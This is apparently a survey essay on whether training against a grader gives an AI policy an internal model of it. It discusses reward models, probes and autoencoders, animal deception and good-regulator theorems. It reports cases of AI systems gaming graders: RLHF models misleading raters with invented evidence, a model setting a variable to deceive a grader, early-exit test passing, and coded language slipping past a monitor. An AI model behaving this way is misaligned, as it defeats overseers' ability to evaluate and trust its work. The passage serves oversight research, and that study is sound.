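# Whether optimizing against a target instills an internal model of that target

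## What the question is and what counts as a model

Developers build most modern AI systems by optimizing them against an evaluator, which may be a human rater, a suite of software tests, or a second network that outputs scores. The evaluator is the *target* of the optimization, and it is also a *grader* when its job is to score the system's output. This training may give the system habits that happen to score well, while the reason they score well exists only in the training process. Or it may give the system an internal model of the target, which is a state that carries information about the evaluator and that the system uses to choose its behavior. As long as the grader stays the same, an observer may be unable to tell from the outputs which one the system has. The difference can show up when the grader is replaced or removed.

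Confident-sounding answers are a convenient example because the grader's preference for them is well documented. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared how different wordings scored on a reward model, which is a network that predicts human ratings. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with words that stress certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters also disliked hedging but did not particularly favor emphatic certainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested favored high stated confidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the state of the art, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer. All five scored a flatly stated wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When the hedge was added to the correct answer instead, the models'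 accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

Suppose a developer trains a language model against one of these graders, and the trained model sounds confident. The grader may not be the whole cause. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that pretrained models are already overconfident. But part of the explanation is that the grader marks down hedging, and the question is whether the trained model now represents that fact internally.

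### How a grader's taste reaches a model

In reinforcement learning, a system observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that rewarded actions become more likely. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the version that developers use for language models, in which the situation is a prompt, the action is usually a whole answer, and the model receives a single reward after finishing the answer.

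That reward often comes from a reward model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people mark the answer they prefer. A network then learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The reward model is therefore designed to model human preferences, but it is separate from the policy, which can run without it once training ends. Whether the policy learns its own model of those preferences is a different question.

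The adjustment itself follows a short formula. The change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient term gives the direction to move the parameters to make action $a$ more likely in situation $s$. $\Psi$ is a single number for how good the action was, and a negative value makes the action less likely. The formula doesn't include why the grader gave the answer that score or what kind of thing the grader is. But over many thousands of answers, the pattern of these numbers carries a lot of information about the grader, so we can't tell from the formula alone what the policy learns.

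Suppose a toy policy has one adjustable number, which sets how often it states an answer flatly rather than hedging, and the grader gives flat answers $d$ more points than hedged ones. Developers usually also penalize a policy for drifting from its starting point, with some strength $\beta$. Under the standard penalty, the optimal policy multiplies its original odds of a flat answer by $e^{d/\beta}$. With $d = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the multiplier is about 55, which raises the probability of a flat answer from 50% to 98%. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) raises the worry that training on raters' preferences can make a strong habit of a turn of phrase they favor even slightly. The toy policy now gives the higher-scoring kind of answer almost every time, although only one number inside it has changed.

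### Three places the fact can sit

The fact about the grader can sit in the selection process alone. The cleanest case is best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes, say, sixteen answers and a reward model picks out the one with the highest score. Users then read confident prose although no weight in the language model has changed. Something similar can hold after training. Raters may dislike hedges because they take them for ignorance, and that reason can stay with the raters while the policy keeps only the behavior. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a reason of this sort, which explains a behavior but which the behaving system nowhere represents, a free-floating rationale.)

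Training can also store the grader's taste in the weights as a fixed habit, as it does in the toy policy. The habit can be fine-grained enough that a policy hedges about medicine but never about geography, if training rewarded that. But the policy will behave the same way whoever is grading.

The network may instead compute, for each prompt, a representation of the current grader and its preferences, and choose its wording accordingly. The weights encode how to compute this representation, but the representation itself exists only at run time. The distinction matters when graders disagree. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes a spectrum of reward schemes, some of which favor overconfidence and some underconfidence. If the scheme changed, a policy with a fixed habit would need retraining, while a policy with a run-time model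 would only need to infer which scheme it was under.

The line between a habit and a run-time model is blurry. "Hedge if the prompt mentions calibration" is a habit with a trigger, and a long enough list of triggers would pass for a model. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks a general version of this question, whether language models work by representation or entirely by memorization and table look-up, and emphasizes robustness. A representation helps keep behavior steady under small changes of circumstance, including changes the system never encounters, while a list of triggers works only for the cases it covers.

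### Looking inside a network

While a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers have several ways to extract readable information from them.

A probe is a simple classifier, or a direction, that picks out one concept in a model's activations. Fein and colleagues built one for hedging. They took a reward model's average activation on hedged answers and subtracted its average on the same answers without the hedge. How far a new activation points along the resulting direction indicates how strongly the model represents hedging. When they removed that direction from the activations, the bias against hedging shrank in all five reward models. Adding or suppressing a direction to see how the output changes is called steering. Fein and colleagues probed the grader, but the same technique can be used to look for a representation of the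 grader inside a policy.

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. Without that guess, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits each activation into a few features from a large learned dictionary, and someone then has to work out what each feature means.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns the activation into prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model together. One writes a short description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Their NLAs recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations, though the descriptions also contain invented details. In one training transcript, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros, used one anyway, and set a variable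 to indicate that it hadn't. The NLA's text described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

### Three tests

With these tools, we can define "has a model of the target" more exactly, mainly through three tests, each stronger than the one before.

A system passes the **outsider test** if someone who sees only its behavior can infer the target. This test is very easy to pass. Given the toy policy's odds before and after training, and the value of $\beta$, anyone can solve for $d$ and recover the grader's taste exactly. A key passes too, since a locksmith can work out a good deal about the lock from it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) does not count good behavior alone as evidence of a model. Its example is a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a look-up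 table of move sequences. It seems unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

The **readout test** asks whether a researcher can read information about the target off the system's internal states, using a simple tool such as a linear probe. The tool has to be simple because a complicated decoder could do the inferring itself. "Information" has its technical sense here. Yetman requires that the internal state $R$ and the feature $z$ share mutual information:

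$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z) > 0$$

$H$ is entropy, the average surprise in a variable, so the condition holds only if learning $z$ makes $R$ less surprising. A habit that is the same on every prompt has zero entropy, so it carries no information about which grader is present.

Li and colleagues add two checks to rule out trivial passes. The same kind of simple probe must not be able to recover the information directly from the input or from the output. Both checks matter for graders. A prompt may state what the grader rewards, and a probe that recovers this from the activations may only be detecting the prompt. Likewise, a policy asked to describe its grader will almost inevitably represent that description in its activations, because it has to produce it.

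*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing to an old philosophical tradition that explains representation in terms of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. But a system can carry information without using it, so the **intervention test** also requires that changing the internal state changes behavior in the way the supposed model predicts. Li and colleagues point out that one part of a network's middle layer could contain a perfect model while the later layers read only the other part. Their example of a network that passes the test was trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and had a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing that neuron at zero produced negative text, and fixing it at one produced positive text. Yetman stresses that the change in behavior has to fit the content of the state, because a representation can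 be used for something unrelated to its content, as when someone mops up milk with a map of Toronto.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a small intervention test on a grader's taste, using Claude Opus 4.6. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd one. Opus always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description of the activation at one token of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference back into the network at that token. Odd answers became more common, and a random change had less effect. This passes the intervention test, but the researchers call the model's behavior on this prompt brittle. The prompt also spelled out the reward, so the experiment tests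 a taste the model has just read, which is an easier case than a taste it picked up in training.

Having a model of the grader doesn't guarantee a good score. Yetman points out that someone who consistently lines a map up the wrong way round will get lost but still has a map. Having a model is also a matter of degree. Li and colleagues mention a network trained on the board game Othello that has an internal model of the board but also relies on brittle shortcuts.

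### Where the question came from

In early 2019 Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *Thoughts on Human Models*, which argues for more work on AI systems that don't use models of people. Their example is a system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its builders test it on made-up city data and like the designs it proposes. If the system used only knowledge of transit, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, the evidence is weaker, because the system may have fitted the design to that approval. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence between the output and the audit, much as an exam score is weaker evidence of what a student knows if the student studied past exams.

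Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem. Auditors who reject odd designs and debug the system until they see one they like are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization. They consider it weaker than in-loop optimization, where the system itself optimizes against a human model, because the in-loop pressure acts more often. They offer this as an intuition, without measurements. Training against a reward model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the pressure is automatic and can run for millions of batches, but the human model is outside the policy.

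Rohin Shah, also of DeepMind, discussed the argument with Garrabrant in a conversation that Rob Bensinger published as an edited transcript in 2021. Shah began by arguing that a system's task mostly determines how much it learns about people, so a system working on physics would need to learn little and one working on marketing a lot. Garrabrant answered that many safety proposals have people oversee the system's reasoning as well as its results, which gives it reason to learn about them even when the task is physics. Shah accepted the point but concluded that, if so, a ban on human models would also make developers give up oversight that could make systems much safer. By then, Garrabrant was mainly concerned with inspection. He thought people might learn to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans, but he was far less hopeful about distinguishing an honest use of a human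 model from a manipulative one.

The exchange did not settle how often ordinary training produces a model of the evaluator. One view is that the system doesn't need to represent anything, since selection can keep whatever behavior works. Another is that success against a target implies a model of it, at least when the success is good enough. A third is that describing the evaluator once and deriving the behavior from it can take fewer bits than listing the behaviors one by one, so a training process that favors simple policies will favor policies that model the evaluator. A fourth is that a language model has already learned about raters and graders from its pretraining text, so later training only has to put this knowledge to use.

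## The view that the system need represent nothing

The simplest of the four accounts attributes the system's behavior to selection alone. The evaluator's tastes and blind spots explain why that behavior survived, but the system need not represent them. Philosophers and biologists developed this idea for animals long before anyone trained a language model, and the animal cases are still the clearest.

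### Dennett's free-floating rationales

When a predator comes near the nest, many ground-nesting birds flutter away dragging a wing as if it were broken. The predator chases what looks like an easy meal, and the bird leads it away from the young. In *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, Daniel Dennett (1983) asked what a bird would have to know to be a deceiver in the full sense, and wrote out its reasoning as a soliloquy. The bird notes that it can't defend its chicks, that the predator will soon find them unless something distracts it, that the predator would chase a parent only if it thought it could catch one, and that a useless wing would give it that belief. The soliloquy contains a fairly rich model of the predator, with desires, beliefs and a theory of how evidence changes those beliefs.

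Dennett thought it extremely unlikely that any bird has this soliloquy in its head. More realistically, the bird feels a sudden urge to do its broken-wing dance when a predator appears. But the soliloquy still explains the dance, because the display evolved through its power to fool predators. According to Dennett, nobody recognized that power, including the bird and its ancestors. This is his standard example of a free-floating rationale, and he defended the term by arguing that such reasons are predictive. For example, some moths have eye spots on their wings that deceive birds, but we shouldn't expect eye spots where the only predators are bats, which can barely see. Someone who knows the predator's weakness can predict the prey's tricks without knowing anything about the prey's brain.

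Benzon (2015), in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales*, objects that the term "free-floating rationale" turns an idea into a thing. He argues that the rationale is a concept in the observer's mind that matches a real pattern of interaction between parent, chicks and predator. Dennett compares rationales to centers of gravity, which asteroids had before anyone existed to calculate them. The two disagree about what kind of thing a reason is, but they agree that the bird doesn't have this one, and that agreement is what matters for trained systems.

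In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett turned his caution into a rule that one shouldn't credit an animal with comprehension if competence is enough to explain its behavior. Clatterbuck (2018) quotes and examines the rule in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*. Dennett's book also sorts minds into grades. Darwinian creatures run on inherited behavior, and Skinnerian creatures learn by trial and error. Popperian creatures can try out an action in an internal model of their surroundings before acting, and Gregorian creatures, which for Dennett means humans, can think about the models themselves. Reinforcement learning resembles Skinnerian learning. In these terms, the view is that a policy can remain Skinnerian however well it scores.

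Clatterbuck worries that a rule like this depends on strong assumptions about which minds exist and how they came about. Almost any single behavior has both a simple and a sophisticated explanation, so observers need a principle for choosing between them, and that principle needs a justification. The psychologist Lloyd Morgan justified his older version of the rule by arguing that, in evolution, higher faculties build on lower ones, which must already be in place. That argument is weaker for a language model, which may hold a great deal of knowledge about people before anyone starts to reward it. The sophisticated mechanism could then exist before the simple habit.

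### A predator's flash

Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash a pattern as they fly, and a perched female of the same species answers after a characteristic delay. *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris* (Lloyd, 1965) describes how females of another genus, *Photuris*, imitate this answer to catch and eat the males. Lloyd walked around at night imitating *Photinus* males with a pocket flashlight to find females, and on five occasions *Photuris* females answered instead. One in Virginia replied after 5.5 seconds at 14 °C, the delay of the local *Photinus* species. One in Illinois replied after 2.2 seconds at 21 °C, the delay of a different species there.

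Lloyd watched another female in Florida for half an hour. The males of the prey species gave two short pulses about two seconds apart, and she usually flashed once, about a second after the second pulse. She answered twelve passing males, and all came at least part of the way. One flew into the stream and two landed in the grass below her. Eight came within a meter before she stopped answering. The last landed about seven centimeters away, and a few flashes later she was holding and chewing on him.

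To carry out the trick, a *Photuris* female has to detect a pattern of light and flash after the right delay, but she need not represent that the male is looking for a mate or that he takes her for one. She also answered a flashlight flashed in the right rhythm, which supports this reading. After failing to attract the males of one Florida species with various flashes, Lloyd copied the reply that a *Photuris* female had just given him, and several males came.

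Still, the female firefly responds to the male she is luring. Her flashes became much dimmer as each male got closer, and she stopped answering the two in the grass, presumably because she could no longer see them. Lloyd ended by asking how many flash patterns one female can imitate, and in 1975 he reported that females of one *Photuris* species adjust their reply to the male's pattern. That is a list of triggers, possibly a short one, but each trigger depends on which target is present.

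### The plover and the intruder

The plover is a harder case for this view than the firefly. Carolyn Ristau, who studies animal cognition, became interested in the plover after hearing Dennett remark at a workshop that injury-feigning birds perform an innate response without purpose or deception. Many biologists similarly thought the display was a fixed convulsion, perhaps caused by a conflict between fleeing and attacking, that a bird performs in random directions when it notices a threat.

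Ristau's team tested this on a Virginia barrier island by having people walk near the young of nesting plovers, sometimes following a displaying bird and sometimes ignoring it. In 44 of 45 cases, following the bird to the end of its display would have left the intruder farther from the nest or chicks. In all 13 cases where a bird flew to a new position before displaying, it flew closer to the intruder, and in 11 of them it also flew closer to the center of the intruder's field of view. When the intruder ignored the display, the bird broke off and approached again in 17 of 31 cases, and in 9 others it carried on or displayed more intensely. In the only five cases where the intruder followed, the bird never approached again.

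A separate experiment tested whether plovers respond to a person's attention. Two people in different clothes walked the same path, 15 to 25 meters from the dunes where the birds nested. One looked toward the dunes and the other looked out to sea, and each sat down for a while partway along. The plovers stayed off their nests longer when the person was looking at the dunes. But the head and body turn with the eyes, so the birds may have been responding to posture.

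The samples are small and the intruders were human, but birds displaying in random directions wouldn't choose the right one 44 times in 45. The results fit a few rules about position, such as "get in front of the intruder, and if it doesn't follow, go back and start again". A plover that approaches again walks normally or flies, which a bird with a broken wing couldn't do. This favors such rules over the idea that the plover is managing the intruder's belief about its wing, since it would then have good reason to keep limping. Ristau herself finds this perplexing. Fear also seems to be part of the trigger, since according to *Distraction Displays*, tame birds don't perform, and wild ones may stop once they get used to harmless visitors.

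The plover therefore seems to have some internal model of its target. It tracks where the intruder is, whether the intruder is following, and probably something about where the intruder is looking. But it need not represent why dragging a wing works on predators. A trained policy might likewise track a few facts about its grader without representing why its behavior succeeds, which would be explained by the training process.

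### Optimized objects with nothing inside

In machine learning there are cases at the other extreme, where the optimized thing is too simple to model anything. An adversarial input is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave a standard recipe in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$x' = x + \delta \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

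Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, and $L$ the classifier's error. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value increases the error, and every value moves in its direction by the same small amount $\delta$. In their best-known example, a network classified a photo as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for people to notice.

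A linear classifier shows why such small changes are enough. It scores an image $x$ as $w \cdot x$, so changing each pixel value by at most $\delta$ can raise the score by up to $\delta \sum_i |w_i|$. With 150,000 pixel values, an average $|w_i|$ of 0.01 and a $\delta$ of 0.007, the score can rise by 10.5.

For that linear classifier, anyone can subtract the original image from the adversarial one and read off the sign of every weight, so the adversarial image passes the outsider test about as well as anything could. Yet it is a grid of numbers and computes nothing. The program that made the image used its access to the classifier, but the image has no such access. Optimization against a target can therefore fit a thing to the target's weaknesses without giving it a model of them.

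An image only has to work once, whereas a policy has to produce suitable behavior in many situations. The generator in a generative adversarial network is closer to a policy than an image is. Developers train it to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) classes it with the stick insect. The insect's body fools predators all the time, and the generator likewise fools the discriminator with everything it makes, without ever deciding to.

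### The robot hand and the misled raters

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, with rewards based on human judgments of video clips. Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that the raters sometimes saw the hand in front of the ball and believed it was holding the ball. The raters gave those clips positive feedback, so the hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera.

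Lang and Forré's notation shows where the mistaken belief enters. They describe an episode $\xi$ by a list of features $\omega$, such as "the hand holds the ball". $\lambda$ is how far each feature is really present, $\epsilon$ is how far a rater who sees the observation $o$ believes it is present, and $R$ is how much the rater likes it. The true value of an episode and the feedback it receives are then

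$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda(\xi)_\omega R_\omega \qquad\qquad G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon(o)_\omega R_\omega$$

If holding the ball has a true value of 1 and everything else has a true value of 0, a hand that hovers so that it appears to hold the ball has a true value of 0 but gets feedback of 1. Training follows the feedback, so it pushes the policy toward whatever makes $\epsilon$ larger than $\lambda$. But $\epsilon$ is a property of the raters, and only the total feedback affects the policy.

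The hand supports this view about as well as any example could. People judged the clips afterward, so the hand had no information while it moved about who would watch or what they would believe, and no state inside it could have tracked the raters. It could still acquire a fixed habit that suited the camera angle. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding visual cues to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

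Language models are a less clear case. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks: answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge each result. Training made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and their faulty programs had fewer of the errors that people usually check for.

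Behavior like this looks designed for its audience, as the broken-wing display does. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether the models represented the people judging them. They did try a type of probe that had worked on models with deliberately planted flaws, but it didn't work on these. That probe was meant to catch a model about to give a bad answer, so its failure is little evidence about whether the model represents its raters. Selection could have produced the whole effect by keeping whatever style of argument got past hurried readers. A model that has read millions of arguments between people could also have had some idea of what convinces them, and the error rates would look the same either way.

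### Reward as a cause of habits

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, is the best-known statement of the view for reinforcement learning. Turner argues that reward, which arrives after an action, strengthens whatever computations produced that action. He therefore rejects the common description of a trained agent as something that tries to get reward. If a robot picks up trash by detecting it and moving toward it, a reward strengthens those two behaviors, and the robot need not represent the reward itself. The robot could end up pursuing reward only if thoughts about reward were already among the computations that led to the rewarded actions.

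Turner allows that an agent could come to care about reward, but claims that this would need its own explanation and doesn't follow from training the agent with reward.

This seems right as far as it goes, but it covers less ground than the view needs. The essay is about what an agent comes to value, and a policy can model its raters without valuing their approval or the reward. A salesperson who cares only about commission still learns what customers believe. Turner's condition also matters more for language models than for a robot that collects trash, because a language model may produce thoughts about graders from the start. If some of them happen to improve the score, the same update will strengthen them. (Reward-seeking in the stricter sense, where the model represents a grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, needs separate evidence.)

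Success on many varied problems need not show that a system has an internal model of its grader, because a single trick can work on all of them if the grader is the same each time. Suppose a developer trains a coding model on ten thousand different problems, with a test program that counts a solution as correct if it exits with the code for success. A model that learns to exit early with that code will pass all ten thousand. It has learned only one line of code, but an observer who sees a perfect score on problems in graph theory, text processing and numerical analysis may conclude that it understands its grader very well.

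### Conditioned response or strategy

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind need to distinguish tricks like this from strategic deception, because developers need correctly labeled examples to test a deception detector. They adapt a scale of deception from animal research. Conditioned deception, which ranks above the stick insect's kind, responds to the situation, but an instinct or a learned reflex can explain it. For example, an opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. Similarly, a language model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. In tactical deception, the deceiver acts to affect someone else's mind. A poker player bluffs because of a belief about how the opponent will react, and would play differently with a different belief.

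Biologists separate innate reflexes from learned ones, but Smith and colleagues drop that distinction for language models, where all behavior comes from some stage of training.

Their test is to change the cues about the target and see whether the behavior changes too. A dog that has learned to whine at the door, and plays in the garden once it is let out, may have a theory about what its owner believes, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. If the owner is obviously skeptical and the dog keeps whining anyway, that is some evidence that the whining is a reflex. By this standard the plover does better than the dog, since it changes tactics when the intruder doesn't follow it.

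One of their machine examples is a model that researchers trained to summarize loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The researchers deliberately biased the data so that favoring certain nationalities earned reward, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavored groups in more critical language, which passed the monitor and still gave the second copy the information it needed to make the rewarded decisions. The model might have been planning to hide information from the monitor, or it might have acquired a reflex to write more harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a reflex, because the training environment was so narrow, but they say that settling the question would take further investigation.

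This view seems reasonable, for the same reason as with the ten thousand coding problems. The monitor never changed, so the system had nothing to gain from keeping track of it.

### When the evaluator changes

A trick that fits one evaluator's weakness should stop working on an evaluator without that weakness. In nature, this change is slow because it depends on the target evolving. *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi* notes that the harm from being deceived can start an evolutionary arms race, and *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* reports that males of one prey species avoid the lure. A predator with a fixed set of replies can't work out how to fool a warier male, so a better reply has to evolve in its lineage through selection.

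For a trained policy, the equivalent of selection is more training. The view therefore predicts that if researchers stop the training, replace the grader, and tell the policy about the replacement, a policy that has only a habit should behave as before. Its score should fall wherever the new grader's criteria differ from the old one's, and should recover only after the policy has trained on the new grader's rewards for a while.

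Consider the toy policy from earlier, which answers flatly 98% of the time. Suppose the old grader gave flat answers $d$ points and hedged ones none, and the new grader does the reverse. The policy's average score drops from $0.98d$ to $0.02d$, well below the $0.5d$ it would have scored without training. Relearning is also slow at first. If we ignore the penalty for drifting and take the policy's adjustable number to be the logarithm of its odds of a flat answer, the average update to that number is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a flat answer. This product is 0.25 for a policy that answers flatly half the time and about 0.02 for this one, so the average update is roughly a thirteenth as large.

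A fixed trick can survive a change of evaluator if the new one has the same weakness. Adversarial images often fool networks other than the one used to make them, and Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to different networks learning similar things. Hiring new raters for the robot hand would probably have changed little, because they would have watched the same two-dimensional video. So continued success with a new evaluator is weak evidence that the system models its evaluator, unless the new one rewards something different.

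Failure to switch isn't decisive either, because even a policy with an excellent model of its grader will carry on as before if nothing in its input reveals that the grader has changed. And a policy that does switch may be using a trigger from training, like the firefly that has a reply for each kind of male. The informative experiment reverses what the grader rewards and announces the reversal in a form that did not appear in training, so that the policy has no learned trigger for it.

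The view is most plausible when the policy was trained against a single grader that never changed and the input contained no information about that grader, as with the robot hand. Each additional grader that rewards different things requires another trigger. Experiments with varied targets can measure whether training evaluators differ enough to require separate triggers. If they do, a policy could replace all of those triggers with one procedure that infers what the current grader rewards.

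## The view that success implies a model of the target

On this view, a system that keeps succeeding against a target must contain some model of it. The idea has a long history in control theory, and several researchers have proved theorems that seem to establish it. But "model" means quite different things in these theorems, and most concern an agent controlling its surroundings, so their implications for a policy and its grader aren't obvious.

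### Conant and Ashby's mapping

The classic statement of this view is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator is anything that responds to a system to control an outcome. For example, when a hunter shoots at a pheasant, the regulator is the hunter's brain, the system is the moving bird and gun, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. Let $S$ be the state of the system, $R$ the regulator's response, and $Z$ the outcome, which $S$ and $R$ together determine. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy $H(Z)$, making the outcome as predictable as possible.

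The proof is short. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes a response that leads to a different outcome $z_2$. It could then shift a little probability toward whichever outcome is more common overall. That would make the outcomes more lopsided and lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal after all. In any given state, then, all the responses of an optimal regulator must lead to the same outcome. We can keep one of those responses for each state and discard the rest without affecting the outcome, which leaves a rule that assigns exactly one response to each state:

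$$h: S \to R$$

The "model" consists only of this rule. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators don't follow such a rule, because they vary between equally good responses, but call those regulators unnecessarily complex.

Suppose a policy faces two graders, one who approves only flat answers and one who approves only hedged ones, and the prompt names the grader. The policy's rule is then a table with two entries. If both graders approve only flat answers, the rule can be to always answer flatly, and this still counts as a model of the graders. A rule that gets every answer rejected also counts, because an outcome that never varies has zero entropy. The proof also lets the response depend directly on the system's state, so the regulator never has to infer it.

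In a 2021 post called *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper has perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He objected that the theorem doesn't require a regulator to reconstruct the system's variables internally, which is what people usually take "making a model" to mean. Because the theorem allows a constant rule, it doesn't guarantee that a regulator will pass any of the three tests, even the outsider test. Wentworth also proposed a fix in which an information bottleneck inside the regulator can force it to build a real model.

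### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator, including the ones that Conant and Ashby had to leave out. They count a regulator as good if, from a suitable starting point, it and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states forever. An observer can then make a list $K$ of acceptable pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the regulator's internal state and $y$ is the environment's state, such that the system never leaves the list once it is on it. From this list the observer can assign the regulator a belief:

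$$B(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in K \,\}$$

A regulator in state $x$ "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that the list pairs with $x$. A thermostat whose heater is on, for example, might be assigned the belief that the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has a model in the sense that these beliefs always change consistently. After each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every environment state that the old belief and the reading still allow.

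On this view, a doorstop also has a model. It has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, and amounts to "the door is in one of the states in which it stays open". Virgo and colleagues accept this example and call the model trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. A language model policy that answers everything flatly, for a grader who likes flat answers, is like the doorstop. An observer can say that the policy always believes it has such a grader, but this adds nothing to a description of its habit.

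Virgo and colleagues build on Dennett's idea of treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals. They acknowledge that another observer could choose a different list and attribute different beliefs to the same system. Their construction also needs a description of how the environment works before it can produce any beliefs, so it can't be used to infer an unknown target from behavior and doesn't guarantee success on the outsider test either.

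### The spring and the rock

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani argues that definitions of "model" such as Conant and Ashby's include things that plainly use no model. In one example, a golf green slopes so that every putt rolls into the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and by Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of where the hole is.

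Control theorists use a stricter definition of a model in a family of results called the internal model principle. The controller must be in a different state for each state of its environment, which rules out the putter, and its current state must determine its next one. But Thobani shows that a bicycle's suspension spring can meet these conditions. The spring has a different length for each height of the ground under the wheel, and if the ground levels out according to a fixed rule, the spring's length also follows a fixed rule. Yet nothing in the bicycle uses that length to predict the ground. The length also can't change ahead of the ground or keep changing without it, because the ground sets it at each moment.

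One could require that the environment stop influencing the controller once regulation is going well. Thobani replies with the example of a rock on a beach where the waves alternate between high and low. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, a low one drags it to the seabed, and no later wave moves it. The rock also contains something that works as a clock, such as a regular pattern of radiation. One can work out the height of the current wave from the clock's reading and the rock's location. If we group the rock's states by the wave height they correspond to, the groups alternate just as the waves do, so the rock meets the definition.

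Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behavior, which is close to what the intervention test checks. In a language model, the counterpart of the spring is an activation that tracks a grader's preferences only because the prompt just described them.

### Extracting a world model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, require much more of the agent, which lets them prove much more about it. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. If it takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with bounded error.

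The agent receives a goal and acts to achieve it. The simplest goals are to reach some state eventually or to reach it on the next step. Goals can be chained, so that the agent has to achieve them in order, or offered as alternatives, where achieving either is enough. The depth $n$ is the number of goals in the longest chain. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success only has to be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. This condition is called a regret bound, and $\delta$ is the maximum failure rate. With $\delta = 0.1$, the agent's chance of success is at least 90% of a perfect agent's.

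Suppose a researcher wants to know how often pressing a certain button opens a door, and has access only to such an agent. The researcher gives the agent the goal of pressing the button ten times and lets it aim for one of two results: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. Each result requires a different first action, so the agent's first action shows which one it has chosen. If the door really opens 30% of the time, "more than $r$" is the better choice for $r = 0$, 1 or 2. At $r = 3$, "at most $r$" becomes the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. The researcher tries each value of $r$, sees a perfect agent switch at 3, and estimates the probability as 3 in 10 without pressing the button or being told a probability by the agent.

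An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate $\hat P$ is still limited:

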